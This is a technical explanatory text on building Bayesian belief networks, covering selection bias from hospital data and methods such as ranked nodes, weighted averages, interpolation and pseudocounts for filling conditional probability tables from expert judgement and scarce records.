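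Druzdzel and Díez later found that a medical journal had published a version of this example in the 1980s. Knottnerus (1987), in *The Effects of Disease Verification and Referral*, showed that general practitioners also see a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity than in the whole population, because people consult a doctor when they have symptoms. If only the symptom affects who consults a doctor, the probability of disease given the presence or absence of the symptom is the same among patients as in the whole population.

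That fact allows a builder to use both sources safely. The hospital gives a probability of disease of 0.92045 with the symptom and 1/175 = 0.0057 without it, and both figures hold in the town too. If p is the share of townspeople with the symptom, the prevalence must be their average:

0.01597 = 0.92045p + 0.0057(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.0112, and Bayes's rule then gives the town's sensitivity, 0.646. The calculation is valid only if the disease has no effect on admission except through the symptom.

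### A hospital network that fails in its own hospital

Taking every number from the population in which the network will be used would have worked for the two doctors, and textbooks on diagnostic tests give similar advice. By that advice, QMR-DT, whose priors Shwe and colleagues took from hospital discharges, would need link strengths that describe hospital patients. But Druzdzel and Díez's other example shows that a network can be wrong even when all its figures come from the right hospital.

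Here a rare disease has two symptoms, and either can bring a person to hospital. Each symptom occurs in 90% of people with the disease and 0.1% of people without it, independently of the other. The hospital admits everyone with both symptoms, 70% of people with one, and 0.1% of people with neither. The copy of the article on the website of Díez's university gives the prevalence as 10⁻⁵, but its main results follow from 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the figures below use that. In a population of 20 million, 1,000 people would have the disease:

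| Symptoms | Disease, everyone | Disease, admitted | No disease, everyone | No disease, admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 810 | 810 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the first | 90 | 63 | 19,979 | 13,985 |
| Only the second | 90 | 63 | 19,979 | 13,985 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 19,959,022 | 19,959 |
| Total | 1,000 | 936 | 19,999,000 | 47,950 |

Someone with both symptoms has the disease with probability 810/830, or 0.976, inside the hospital and outside it.

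Now suppose that a builder draws an arrow from the disease to each symptom and fills in the tables from the hospital's records. The prevalence is 936 out of 48,886, or 0.019. Each symptom occurs in 93.3% of patients with the disease (the article prints 92.7%) and 29.2% of the others. The network multiplies these figures as if the symptoms were independent among patients with the same diagnosis:

0.0191 × 0.933² / (0.0191 × 0.933² + 0.981 × 0.292²) = 0.166

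Every number is accurate, but the answer is 0.166 when it should be 0.976. Multiplying 0.292 by itself implies that about 4,090 of the patients without the disease have both symptoms, but only 20 do. Many of these patients came in because of a single symptom, so those who have the first symptom are much less likely to have the second. The probability of the second symptom is only 0.14% among patients without the disease who have the first, compared with 41% among those who don't.

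This is Berkson's bias, which Joseph Berkson described in 1946. Two independent variables become dependent within a group if both affected which cases were selected for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate it with two coins. When someone reports that at least one coin landed tails, the second must be tails if the first is heads, but is equally likely to be heads or tails if the first is tails. Similarly, two diseases that are independent in a town may be correlated among its hospital patients, and a program that learns a graph from hospital records will probably draw an arrow between them.

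Druzdzel and Díez call a variable such as admission a selection variable, because it determines which cases enter the data. Adding it to the graph does not correct the network if the builder keeps the hospital figures in the other tables. The hospital admits everyone with both symptoms, so the extra table multiplies both sides of the calculation by 1, and the answer is still 0.166.

### Which tables a builder can carry over

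Their rule for moving numbers between populations depends on the graph. The builder draws the graph for the general population, including the selection variable, and looks for paths that follow the arrows. A variable is an ancestor of admission if such a path leads from it to admission. If a variable is not an ancestor of admission, its table is the same in the hospital as in the general population. In symbols, for a variable X that is not an ancestor of the selection variable A,

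Pr(x | pa(x), a) = Pr(x | pa(x))

where pa(x) stands for the values of X's parents. This follows from the basic property of a belief network, that a variable is independent of everything except its descendants once its parents are known.

Suppose the hospital in the first example also runs a blood test for the disease, but only after admission. The test result has an arrow from the disease and none to admission, so the builder can use the hospital's figures for the test's sensitivity and specificity in a network of the whole town. The builder cannot use the hospital's tables for the disease and the symptom, because both variables are ancestors of admission. If general practitioners began to use the blood test and sent people with positive results to hospital, the test result would also become an ancestor of admission, and the builder could no longer use the hospital's table for it.

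Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved that the rule cannot be loosened without further information. Selected data alone determine Pr(y | x) if and only if Y is independent of selection given X. In a probability table, X stands for all the parents of Y, and the condition fails whenever Y is an ancestor of the selection variable. For example, if half of a population has a symptom, and a clinic sees 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't, then 90% of its patients have the symptom. A population in which 90% of people have the symptom and everyone is equally likely to visit the clinic would produce the same records, so collecting more records does not help.

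Outside data can sometimes fill the gap, as the town's prevalence did. Bareinboim and colleagues look for a set of variables C that accounts for the selection and that someone has also measured, together with X, in the whole population. Then

Pr(y | x) = Σ Pr(y | x, c, selected) · Pr(c | x), summed over the values of C

Suppose attendance at a clinic depends only on age, and 80% of the clinic's smokers are over 60. If a disease affects 10% of smokers over 60 and 2% of younger smokers, the clinic's records will show it in 8.4% of smokers. But if a census shows that 25% of all smokers are over 60, the correct figure for all smokers is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 4%.

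### Repairing a hospital network

For a builder who has only hospital data and wants a network only for the hospital, Druzdzel and Díez offer a different test. The builder can delete the selection variable and take every table from the hospital if the graph is "linearly ordered" for that variable. This means that whenever the selection variable or one of its ancestors has two parents, an arrow joins the two parents. In symbols, for every X that is A or an ancestor of A,

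if Y and Z are different parents of X, then Y ∈ pa(Z) or Z ∈ pa(Y)

If the condition holds, the product of the hospital tables is the correct distribution for the hospital:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ | a) = Π Pr(xᵢ | pa(xᵢ), a)

The network with one symptom passes, because admission has only the symptom as a parent and the symptom has only the disease. The network with two symptoms fails, because both symptoms are parents of admission and no arrow joins them. The repair is to add an arrow from the first symptom to the second, which gives the second symptom this table among hospital patients:

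| | First symptom present | First symptom absent |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.928 | 0.9998 |
| No disease | 0.0014 | 0.412 |

For a patient with both symptoms, the network now multiplies 0.0191 × 0.933 × 0.928 = 0.0165 for disease and 0.981 × 0.292 × 0.0014 = 0.0004 for no disease, so the probability of disease is again 0.976.

A builder can repair any graph in this way. The builder puts the variables in an order in which parents come before their children, draws an arrow from each of admission's other parents to the last one, then does the same for that parent's own parents, and so on back through the graph. The added arrows make the tables larger. If a disease has ten symptoms and each can lead to admission, the original network needs 21 numbers. After the repair, the tenth symptom has the disease and the other nine symptoms as parents, and the network needs 2,047 numbers, as many as a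 complete list of the combinations of the eleven variables would need.

Druzdzel and Díez doubted that an expert filling in the new rows could even say whether the second symptom is more common or less common in hospital patients who have the first, let alone give both numbers. Neither symptom influences the other, and the arrow between them exists only because of which people are admitted to hospital. If the network explains its conclusions to users, it also has to distinguish such arrows from causal ones.

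They therefore recommend a network for the general population, which also gives correct answers in any hospital, provided that the user enters whatever led to the patient's admission or the network includes admission as a variable. In the town of the first example, 75% of hospital patients have the disease, but the general network starts from 1.6% if nobody enters the symptom or the admission.

### What an expert has seen

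An expert's experience is a selected sample too. Druzdzel and Díez cite experiments in which people very precisely matched the frequencies of events they had observed. A consultant with an equally good memory, asked how often the symptom occurs in people with the disease, would answer 99.9%. That is correct for the consultant's patients but not for the town, where the figure is 65%. If a builder combined this consultant's answers with a prevalence from a yearbook, the network would give 0.057, as it did with the hospital's records.

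Comparing the answers with the hospital's files would not reveal the error, because the files reflect the same selection of patients. The Utrecht team tested its two oncologists against patients from their own hospital. This was a reasonable test for a network that the same hospital would use, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the numbers would be elsewhere.

Admission is only one of many selection variables. Doctors mostly collect data on people who are alive, and a mechanic sees machines that somebody has sent for repair. Druzdzel and Díez think the main difficulty with their recommendation is getting experts to estimate figures for the general population, and they do not propose a way of questioning experts that would overcome it. Knottnerus suggests a partial remedy for records by estimating the probability of disease given the symptom from patients whom doctors referred before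 anyone knew whether they had the disease.

### Tests studied in selected patients

Published studies of diagnostic tests have selection variables of their own. Lu and Dendukuri (2026) observed that researchers had not systematically drawn causal graphs for such studies, and drew them for five common biases in *Using Directed Acyclic Graphs to Illustrate Common Biases in Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. One bias arises when the result of a cheap test determines who gets the accurate one. In their example, everyone who tested positive for human papillomavirus had a colposcopy, an invasive examination, but only a random sample of those who tested negative did.

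Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a test detects 80 of them and correctly clears 810 of the other 900. If doctors verify all 170 positive results but only a tenth of the 830 negative ones, the verified group contains 80 detected cases and two missed ones. The sensitivity then appears to be 80/82, or 98%, instead of 80%, and the specificity appears to be 81/171, or 47%, instead of 90%. Multiplying the counts of verified negative results by ten restores the correct figures, but a builder can do this only if the study reports what fraction of the negative results doctors verified.

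Other differences between populations are real, so correcting for sampling does not remove them. Lu and Dendukuri give the example of an immunoassay for chlamydia that is more accurate in patients aged 24 or under. In children, HIV infection makes the tuberculin skin test less accurate and raises the risk of tuberculosis. The network needs age or HIV status as an additional parent of the test result. A builder who leaves it out has to assume that the patients the network is used for have the same mix of ages or HIV status as those in the study.

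### From one city to another

Pearl and Bareinboim set sampling aside and asked when a result from one population holds in another that really differs from it. They imagined a treatment tested in Los Angeles and a New York population that is older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities at each age, researchers can reweight the results for each age by New York's age distribution, as with the smokers.

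The argument changes if the researchers recorded language skills, which only reflect age. New Yorkers may be the same age as Angelenos and acquire the skills earlier, in which case the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, it does not. Data on skills can look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the difference arose. Pearl and Bareinboim record this knowledge in the graph by adding a node that points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the cities. In a causal belief network each mechanism has its own table, so the builder needs new figures only for the marked variables. When the Leeds program moved to other hospitals, the mechanism changed because clinicians used the same term for different things, and the selection changed because general practitioners referred different patients.

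*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) derives the conditions under which a marker that predicts a future disease keeps the same sensitivity, specificity and two predictive values in a new population. The predictive values are the probability of disease after a positive result and the probability of no disease after a negative one. Each of the four measures needs its own condition on how the causes of the disease are distributed, so a network builder cannot assume that any of them stays the same.

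A measure of a treatment's effect can also be inconsistent with a baseline risk from another source, as *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) warns. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 10% to 50% in severe cases and from 50% to 90% in mild ones. The odds of recovery grow ninefold in both groups. If half of all patients are severe cases, overall recovery rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds grow only 5.4-fold. A builder who took the factor of nine from one study and the 30% from another would get 79% instead of 70%.

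### Pooling many studies

Meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, offers another way to use figures from different places. *Combining data and meta-analysis to build Bayesian networks for clinical decision support*, by Perkins and colleagues, describes a network that predicts whether a leg with damaged arteries will survive after surgeons try to save it. The team had data on 521 injuries and a review of 45 articles covering 3,164 repairs. The articles gave the risk of amputation for one factor at a time, but the network's tables needed it for combinations of factors. So the team treated each published figure as an average over table entries, like the figure for needle sharers in the HIV network.

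A program then looked for table entries that fitted both these averages and the counts in the data. The more the studies disagreed about a figure, the less it influenced the result. For rows with fewer than 20 cases, the combined estimate could differ greatly from the estimate based on the data alone. One row, for grafts in the lower leg when the arteries were injured at several levels, had only two cases. Its estimated probability of a failed repair was 0.99 from the data alone and 0.49 from the combination.

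The team measured how well the network separated legs that survived from legs that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.68 with tables from the data alone and 0.90 with the published figures. An established scoring system for such injuries scored 0.75. The team tested the network on patients held out in turn from the same data set, so the results do not show how it would do in another hospital.

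The method treats differences between studies as random scatter. If all 45 articles had selected their patients in the same way, they would agree, and the program would give more weight to the error they shared. Four of the network's variables, such as the blood supply to the leg, appeared in neither the data nor the articles. For these, the surgeons weighted the influence of each parent variable, and a formula turned the weights into a table of conditional probabilities.

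## From 2004: computing a table from a few answers

The surgeons' weights went into one of several kinds of formula that network builders have used since the early 2000s for parents that are graded conditions acting together. Noisy-OR does not apply to such parents because it needs causes that can be absent and that work separately. A company, for example, always has some level of staff morale, and the effect of morale depends on the rest of the company. Four parents with three grades each give a table of 81 distributions. The methods below require far fewer distributions, or none, and compute the rest. Each assumes a particular way that the parents combine, which limits the tables it can produce.

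### Asking only about situations an expert can picture

Balaram Das worked on military networks for Australia's defence research organisation. His *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* (2004) uses the example of a small company whose efficiency depends on staff morale, staff training and managerial expertise. All four variables have five grades from very low to very high, so the table has 125 distributions. Das thought that boredom alone would make an expert's answers inconsistent over so many rows. He also thought some rows were hard to answer individually, such as the one for a company with very high morale, untrained staff and incompetent managers. Few experts have seen such a company, and they have to revise their whole picture of business before they can say how it would fare.

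Das therefore asks only about "compatible" configurations. For each grade of each parent, the expert says which grades of the other parents most naturally go with it, and gives the child's distribution for that combination. The expert also gives each parent a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Every row of the table is then a weighted average:

Pr(x | y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ wⱼ · Pr(x | the configuration compatible with yⱼ), summed over the n parents

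For four parents with three grades each, this takes at most 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 distributions and four weights. If each grade of one parent goes with the same grade of the others, the twelve configurations reduce to three. In the company example, they reduce from fifteen to five.

Take the company that the expert could not picture. Suppose morale has weight 0.5 and the other two parents 0.25 each. The expert has said that efficiency is very high with probability 0.8 when all three factors are very high, and with probability 0.005 when all three are very low. The entry is

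Pr(efficiency very high) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.005 + 0.25 × 0.005 = 0.4025

The last two columns give the whole row for two sets of weights:

| Efficiency | All three very low | All three very high | Only morale very high, weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Only morale very high, weights 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Low | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
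| Average | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| High | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Very high | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

With the first set of weights, the company is probably either excellent or dreadful, and very unlikely to be average. Das considered this two-peaked distribution a reasonable description of a confusing situation. But the row literally means that a single factor, picked at random according to the weights, determines the company's efficiency. An expert may well think instead that a company with good morale and bad management would be mediocre.

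Das did not test the method against known tables, because he thought such tables seldom exist. He argued that an expert filling in the remaining rows would start from the answers already given and settle somewhere between them, and he proved that a weighted average of those answers lies between them in a precise geometric sense. He also cited research in which simple linear formulas that imitated judges predicted outcomes better than the judges did.

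Averaging gives each parent the same effect in every context, so in Wellman's terms every additive synergy is zero. In the company, raising training from very low to very high adds 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.005), or about 20 percentage points, to the probability of very high efficiency, however good the managers are. If training helps only under competent managers, no choice of weights can represent that.

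The formula can also change a distribution that the expert gave directly. Suppose training has only three grades, and the expert thinks that low training goes most naturally with very low morale and low expertise. The expert has also given a distribution for the row in which all three are low. The formula produces a different distribution for that row, because it takes a quarter of the row from the configuration with very low morale. A builder should restore the expert's distribution.

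### Ranked nodes

In *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks* (2007), Fenton, Neil and Caballero compute the table without asking the expert for any distributions. They treat each graded variable as a position on a hidden scale from 0 to 1. With five grades, very low covers 0 to 0.2, low covers 0.2 to 0.4, and so on. The expert chooses a rule for combining the parents, gives each parent a weight, and says how much the child varies around the result.

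In a project for a telecoms company, the effectiveness of testing depended on the quality of the testing staff (X₁) and of the testing process (X₂). The experts thought the staff mattered three times as much, and settled on a variance of 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1:

effectiveness ~ normal with mean (3X₁ + X₂) / 4 and variance 0.01, cut off at 0 and 1

The cut-off, or truncation, discards whatever part of the bell curve falls outside the scale and stretches the rest so that it adds up to 1. Suppose the staff are very good and the process is very poor. Using the midpoints of the two intervals, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is (2.7 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7, the middle of the interval for "high". That interval reaches one standard deviation either way, so it gets about 68% of the curve. The full row is:

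| Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.158 | 0.684 | 0.158 |

Software that lets each parent take any value in its interval, instead of only the midpoint, gives a slightly flatter row, with about 64% for "high".

The experts had first filled in the 125 entries by hand, and the result contradicted their beliefs. With medium staff, the most likely effectiveness was medium when the process was very poor, high when it was poor, and medium again when it was good. The formula cannot produce such a reversal. It also saved time. In an earlier safety project, six experts had spent 72 person-hours on a single table and had given only 81 of its 324 entries themselves. Fenton and colleagues estimated that the same job would take six person-hours with ranked nodes. For a table of 125 entries, the time fell from 24 person-hours to one and a half. These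 figures don't measure accuracy, since nobody knew the correct tables.

A weighted mean lets a strong parent make up for a weak one, which is sometimes wrong. In another project the parents were the quality of the staff and the effort they put in, and the experts said that testing needs both. For such cases Fenton and colleagues use a weighted minimum. For each parent, the rule calculates a mean in which that parent has its own weight and the others have weight 1, then takes the lowest of these means. A weighted maximum takes the highest instead, for cases where one good parent is enough.

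The weights in these rules are hard to guess. The experts wanted very poor staff with very high effort to give "very low" effectiveness, and very good staff with very low effort to give "low". Fenton and colleagues illustrate the rule with weights of 3 for staff and 1 for effort. With these weights, their formula gives means of 0.3 and 0.5, both one grade too high. Weights of 15 and 3 would give 0.15 and 0.3, matching the experts' descriptions. Comparing a few extreme rows with the experts' answers, as the telecoms project did before choosing a rule, catches such mistakes.

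Ranked nodes also have limits. Every row has a single peak and uses the same variance, although an expert may be sure about good conditions and unsure about bad ones. Raising a parent's grade must always push the child in the same direction. Concentration suffers from both too much work and too little, so workload cannot be its ranked parent until the builder adds a variable that separates normal from abnormal workload. If a parent matters only in some contexts, the builder can make the context a separate parent and write a different rule for each context.

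### Interpolating between elicited rows

Other methods start from a few complete rows and fill the space between them. The cheapest uses only two, one with every parent at its best and one with every parent at its worst. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, study a version called InterBeta. It fits a beta distribution to each of the two rows. This is a curve on the scale from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and it leans towards 1 when α is larger and towards 0 when β is larger. Each remaining row has a weight W between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), usually the average of its parents' positions, and its parameters are

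α = W · α(best) + (1 − W) · α(worst), and likewise for β

Suppose a child has the grades poor, fair and good, and four equally important parents. Let the best row be the beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2, and the worst row the one with 2 and 8. If two parents are at their best and two at their worst, W is 0.5 and the parameters are 5 and 5. Das's formula, given the same two rows and equal weights, produces a very different answer:

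| Grade of the child | All parents best | All parents worst | Two best, two worst: InterBeta | Two best, two worst: Das |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.857 | 0.001 | 0.145 | 0.429 |
| Fair | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.710 | 0.142 |
| Poor | 0.001 | 0.857 | 0.145 | 0.429 |

Both tables fit everything the expert said. To choose between them, the builder needs to ask about only one row that describes a mixed case.

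*Probabilistic ecological risk assessment for deep‐sea mining* used interpolation of this kind in a network for Chatham Rise in the Pacific, so that its experts did not have to supply most of the rows. The weakness of interpolation is that every row lies on a single path from the worst to the best, so two rows with the same W get the same distribution, whichever parents are good. Weighting the parents and asking for a middle row both help, but a parent's effect still cannot depend on the others. The choice of average matters too. A geometric mean gives W = 0 to every row in which any one parent is at its worst. That suits a case where one failure ruins everything, but otherwise it wrongly gives much of the table the worst distribution.

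Functional interpolation asks for more rows and can express more. Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2015), in *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification*, explain it with a small network for human error, the kind that safety analysts use for nuclear plants. The probability that an operator makes an error depends on the complexity of the task (three grades) and the quality of the controls and displays, or interface (four grades). The child has five classes of error probability, from very low (numbered 1 here) to very high (5). Experts supply the four corner rows, where both parents are at an extreme. The method fits a normal curve to each corner and then interpolates the means and the standard deviations. The means are:

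| Task complexity | Excellent interface | Normal | Inadequate | Error-forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | **1.2** | 2.4 | 3.6 | **4.8** |
| Normal | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Very high | **3.5** | 3.9 | 4.3 | **4.7** |

The bold figures come from the experts. For a normal task with an inadequate interface, the mean is 4.0 and the standard deviation 0.45. If each class covers half a unit on either side of its number, the error probability is "high" in about three cases out of four.

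This table contains an interaction that a weighted average cannot represent. With an excellent interface, a very complex task raises the mean by 2.3 classes, but with an error-forcing interface it makes no real difference. The standard deviations range from 0.32 to 0.77 across the corners, so the experts can be more certain in some conditions than in others. The method needs 2ⁿ rows for n parents. Four three-valued parents need 16 rows instead of 81, and ten two-valued parents need 1,024, which is the whole table. The method also smooths over thresholds between the corners. If an interface does no harm until it becomes inadequate and then suddenly causes errors, the interpolated rows will show a gradual rise. Podofillini and colleagues listed validation as a problem, since inside the corners "anything goes".

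### Five methods on two small problems

*Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang, 2016) compares functional interpolation and ranked nodes with three other methods. Two of these, the Elicitation BBN and the Cain calculator, also interpolate between selected rows, and the third, by Røed and colleagues, uses weights. The paper applies all five to two simple examples and checks whether each can represent strong influences, interactions and different degrees of uncertainty, and how its demands grow with the size of the network.

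An interim version that Podofillini and colleagues presented also had time pressure as a parent, alongside task complexity and the interface, so its table had 36 rows. The table had to give a high error probability whenever the interface was error-forcing, and whenever complexity and time pressure were both high.

Such a table is difficult for ranked nodes. If the three parents have equal weights, with complexity and time pressure at their worst (0.9) and the interface at its best (0.1), the weighted mean is 0.63, well short of the top of the scale. A weighted maximum with large weights reaches the top, but then high complexity alone would be enough, which the experts did not say. A weighted minimum would need all three to be bad. Podofillini and colleagues described the method's response as "stiff" and objected that the analyst's choice of function, weights and variance is subjective.

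Mkrtchyan and colleagues found that the methods had trouble representing interactions among several factors and different degrees of uncertainty. Functional interpolation had the least trouble, but the number of questions it requires grows exponentially with the size of the network. The comparison used two constructed examples, so it shows what each formula can represent, but not how often real tables contain such interactions or whether experts answer one method's questions better than another's.

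### Two later evaluations

Blomaard and colleagues addressed the first of these gaps using 34 tables that experts had filled in completely, from networks on honey bees in Britain, food security in Australia and polar bear survival. They rebuilt each table with three methods (InterBeta, ranked nodes and functional interpolation) and measured how far each result was from the original. On the largest table, InterBeta with only the best and worst rows came closer than the other two methods and needed fewer numbers. They recommend adding a weight for each parent, which cut the remaining distance by nearly 30% and still needed 96% fewer numbers than the full table.

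The ranking reflects how well each formula can do at its best, because a program chose the weights that best reproduced the finished table. An expert has to judge the weights without seeing that table. The study also treated the experts' tables as the truth. The hand-filled table in the telecoms project shows that this is risky, because a smooth formula cannot reproduce an expert's mistakes and scores lower for leaving them out.

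Blomaard and colleagues also let the expert choose one good row and one bad row instead of the two extremes, much like Das's compatible configurations. This often worked as well as the standard version, as long as the two rows differed clearly. If one parent dominated, it helped if that parent was at its best in the good row and at its worst in the bad one.

In 2026, Perkusich and colleagues compared Das's method with ranked nodes in a Brazilian software laboratory. They used two networks, one to estimate the value of proposed features and the other to estimate the value of screen designs. Both methods used the same graphs and experts. In 15 test scenarios, the most probable value agreed with the experts' expectation 13 times with Das's method and 8 times with ranked nodes. The experts supplied both the numbers and the expectations, so agreement shows that a method preserved their views but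 not whether those views were right.

Both methods ranked the features and designs that the teams had chosen near the top, but their probabilities differed greatly. For one rejected design, Das's method gave a 77% probability of low value, while ranked nodes gave an 89% probability of high value. Ranked nodes gave almost no probability of low value to any of the 16 alternatives. A likely reason is that a specialist had used the weighted maximum for all six computed tables in the feature network, so one good factor could raise the result. Either method could produce a shortlist, but the choice matters if a team multiplies the probabilities by costs and benefits.

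An earlier comparison, which Perkusich and colleagues cite, found the same trade-off in estimating software effort. Ranked nodes needed fewer answers, but Das's method gave the most accurate model. Only one expert took part in the comparison.

### Grouping the parents that interact

Most of these formulas fail when some parents interact. In September 2025, Drury and colleagues proposed allowing interactions and assuming independence only where it is plausible. Noisy-OR gives each parent its own mechanism for affecting the child, but their model lets several parents share one. The builder sorts the parents into blocks, one per mechanism. Parents within a block may interact freely, while the blocks act independently. Drury and colleagues call this "surjective independence of causal influences" because a surjective mapping can send several parents to the same mechanism. If every block holds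 one parent, the result is the ordinary model with one mechanism per parent.

The human-error table fits this pattern. Complexity and time pressure form one block, which is active only if both are high, and the interface forms the other. Treat each parent as simply good or bad, and suppose the first block produces an error with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.8. Combining the blocks by noisy-OR, with a leak of 0.01, gives:

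| Complexity and time pressure | Good interface | Bad interface |
|---|---|---|
| At most one is high | 0.01 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.80 |
| Both are high | 1 − 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.60 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92 |

Two strengths and a leak fill all eight rows, including the interaction that the weighted mean, minimum and maximum could not express.

The expert first says which parents interact, then how the parents in each block combine. Drury and colleagues expect ordinary conversation to settle much of this. For example, either heavy rain or strong wind may be enough to keep honey bees from foraging, so the two combine by "or". The expert then gives numbers for the few mechanisms instead of the many parents. For this step, the builder can use ranked nodes, interpolation or another of the formulas above.

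Their own worked table computes the probability of the effect as the total weight of the active mechanisms divided by the total weight of all of them. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the first and third mechanisms together give 0.7. The formula gives exactly 0 when no mechanism is active and exactly 1 when all are. Rounded versions of Hepar II failed because of false zeros like these, so a builder would do better to ask for the probabilities in those two rows.

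The three variants add chance between the parents and the mechanisms, between the mechanisms and the child, or at both steps. The third is the most flexible. For four three-valued parents in two blocks of two, with three-valued mechanisms, it needs 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 distributions instead of 81. But the expert has to give probabilities for mechanisms that often don't correspond to anything real, and Drury and colleagues admit that this makes the questions ambiguous. They advise starting with fixed rules inside the blocks and adding chance there only if the experts reject the result.

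They have not yet tested the model on a real network, but plan to build one and compare it with an existing network for the same problem. How much work the model saves the expert will depend on the blocks. In Poole and Mackworth's alarm example, fire and tampering would have to share a block, so the expert would still fill in all four rows of the alarm's table.

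## From 2005: combining scarce data, orderings and several experts

Weighted averages, ranked nodes and interpolation do not use records. Many builders have some records, but too few to fill the table by counting. The Utrecht team reserved its patient files for testing, but a builder can also combine records with an expert's answers, using the records to correct those answers wherever there are enough of them.

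### Counting an opinion as cases

The usual method treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of imaginary cases, or pseudocounts. Suppose an expert puts the probability of a symptom at 0.2, and the builder decides that this opinion is worth ten cases. It then stands for two imaginary patients with the symptom and eight without. If the records contain five real patients for this row of the table, and three of them have the symptom, the combined estimate is (2 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.33. In general,

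estimate = (k + h · p₀) / (n + h)

where k of the n real cases show the symptom, p₀ is the expert's estimate and h is its weight in cases.

The records alone would have given 0.6, from five patients. If none of the five had the symptom, the records alone would have given a false zero, while the combined estimate would be 2/15, or 0.13. A row with no patients keeps the expert's 0.2. With 300 symptomatic patients out of 500, the estimate is 302/510 = 0.59, and the expert's opinion hardly affects it.

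In *Sequential updating of conditional probabilities on directed graphical structures* (1990), Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen showed how to revise a whole network in a similar way as its users collect cases. The graph makes this manageable because the program can update the network locally. In *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (1993), Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues applied the approach to a real medical network, starting from subjective probabilities.

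The formula comes from the beta distribution, which InterBeta also uses. The counts of imaginary patients are its two parameters, so the expert's opinion is a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8. The five patients change these to 5 and 10, which gives a mean of 5/15. Some researchers use the peak of the curve instead of its mean, and for them the same opinion has parameters 3 and 9. Moving parameters from one convention to the other without adjusting them adds or removes one imaginary case for each value of the variable, which is a lot when the whole opinion amounts to only three or four cases.

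### What an opinion is worth

With so few records, the weight largely decides the answer. Here is the estimate for an expert who says 0.2, when 60% of the real patients have the symptom:

| Weight of the opinion | 3 of 5 patients | 30 of 50 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 10 cases | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 100 cases | 0.22 | 0.33 |

An expert who can defend an estimate of 0.2 usually doesn't know whether it is worth ten cases or a hundred, so the builder has to infer the weight from other questions. The builder can ask for a range. An opinion worth ten cases implies that the expert is 90% sure the probability lies between 4% and 43%, while one worth a hundred cases narrows this to between 14% and 27%. The builder can also ask how the expert would react to new cases. If hearing of three symptomatic patients out of five would move the estimate from 0.20 to 0.25, then the weight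 h satisfies (3 + 0.2h) / (5 + h) = 0.25, so h is 35. The two methods may give different weights. If an overconfident expert gives too narrow a range, the weight will be too large, and it will take many more records to correct an error in the estimate.

An expert who works at the hospital that supplied the records may base their opinion partly on the same patients, in which case the formula counts those patients twice.

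Builders who cannot get a weight often use a default. Zhou, Fenton and Zhu (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Bayesian Network Parameter Learning with Monotonic Influence Constraints*, describe two. The first adds one imaginary case for every value of the variable in every row. For a symptom with ten two-valued parents, that makes 2,048 imaginary patients, which may be several times the number of real ones. The second spreads a single imaginary patient over the entire table. If a row has one real patient, who has the symptom, the estimated probability of the symptom in that row is 0.9995, so this default barely changes an estimate based on very few patients.

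In *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, Rohmer (2020) reviewed ten years of work and repeated a call for methods that do without such a weight. Rohmer also found no extensive test comparing all the ways of combining scarce data with experts' knowledge.

### Letting an ordering correct the counts

An expert who offers no numbers at all may still be certain that a brain tumour does not make a coma less likely. Feelders and van der Gaag, in *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters Under Order Constraints* (2006), use such statements to correct the counts. Their example is the small network in which a brain tumour and raised blood calcium can each cause a coma. Fifty patients give these frequencies of coma:

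| | Raised calcium | Normal calcium |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| No tumour | 13 of 14 | 1 of 32 |

By these estimates, a patient with raised calcium has a 93% chance of a coma without a tumour and a 50% chance with one. Physicians would not accept a network with these probabilities. The first column breaks the expert's ordering, so the method pools its two rows and gives both the value (1 + 13) / (2 + 14) = 0.875. The second column obeys the ordering and stays as it is.

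Pooling follows from a general rule, called isotonic regression. Among all tables that obey the ordering, it picks the one with the smallest value of

Σ n · (new estimate − observed frequency)²

summed over the rows, with n the number of cases in each. The row without a tumour pulls its estimate up towards 0.929 and the row with one pulls down towards 0.5. The ordering does not let them cross, so they meet, and they meet close to 0.929 because that row has seven times as many patients. Feelders and van der Gaag point out that the result is also the table that makes the observed data most probable, given the ordering.

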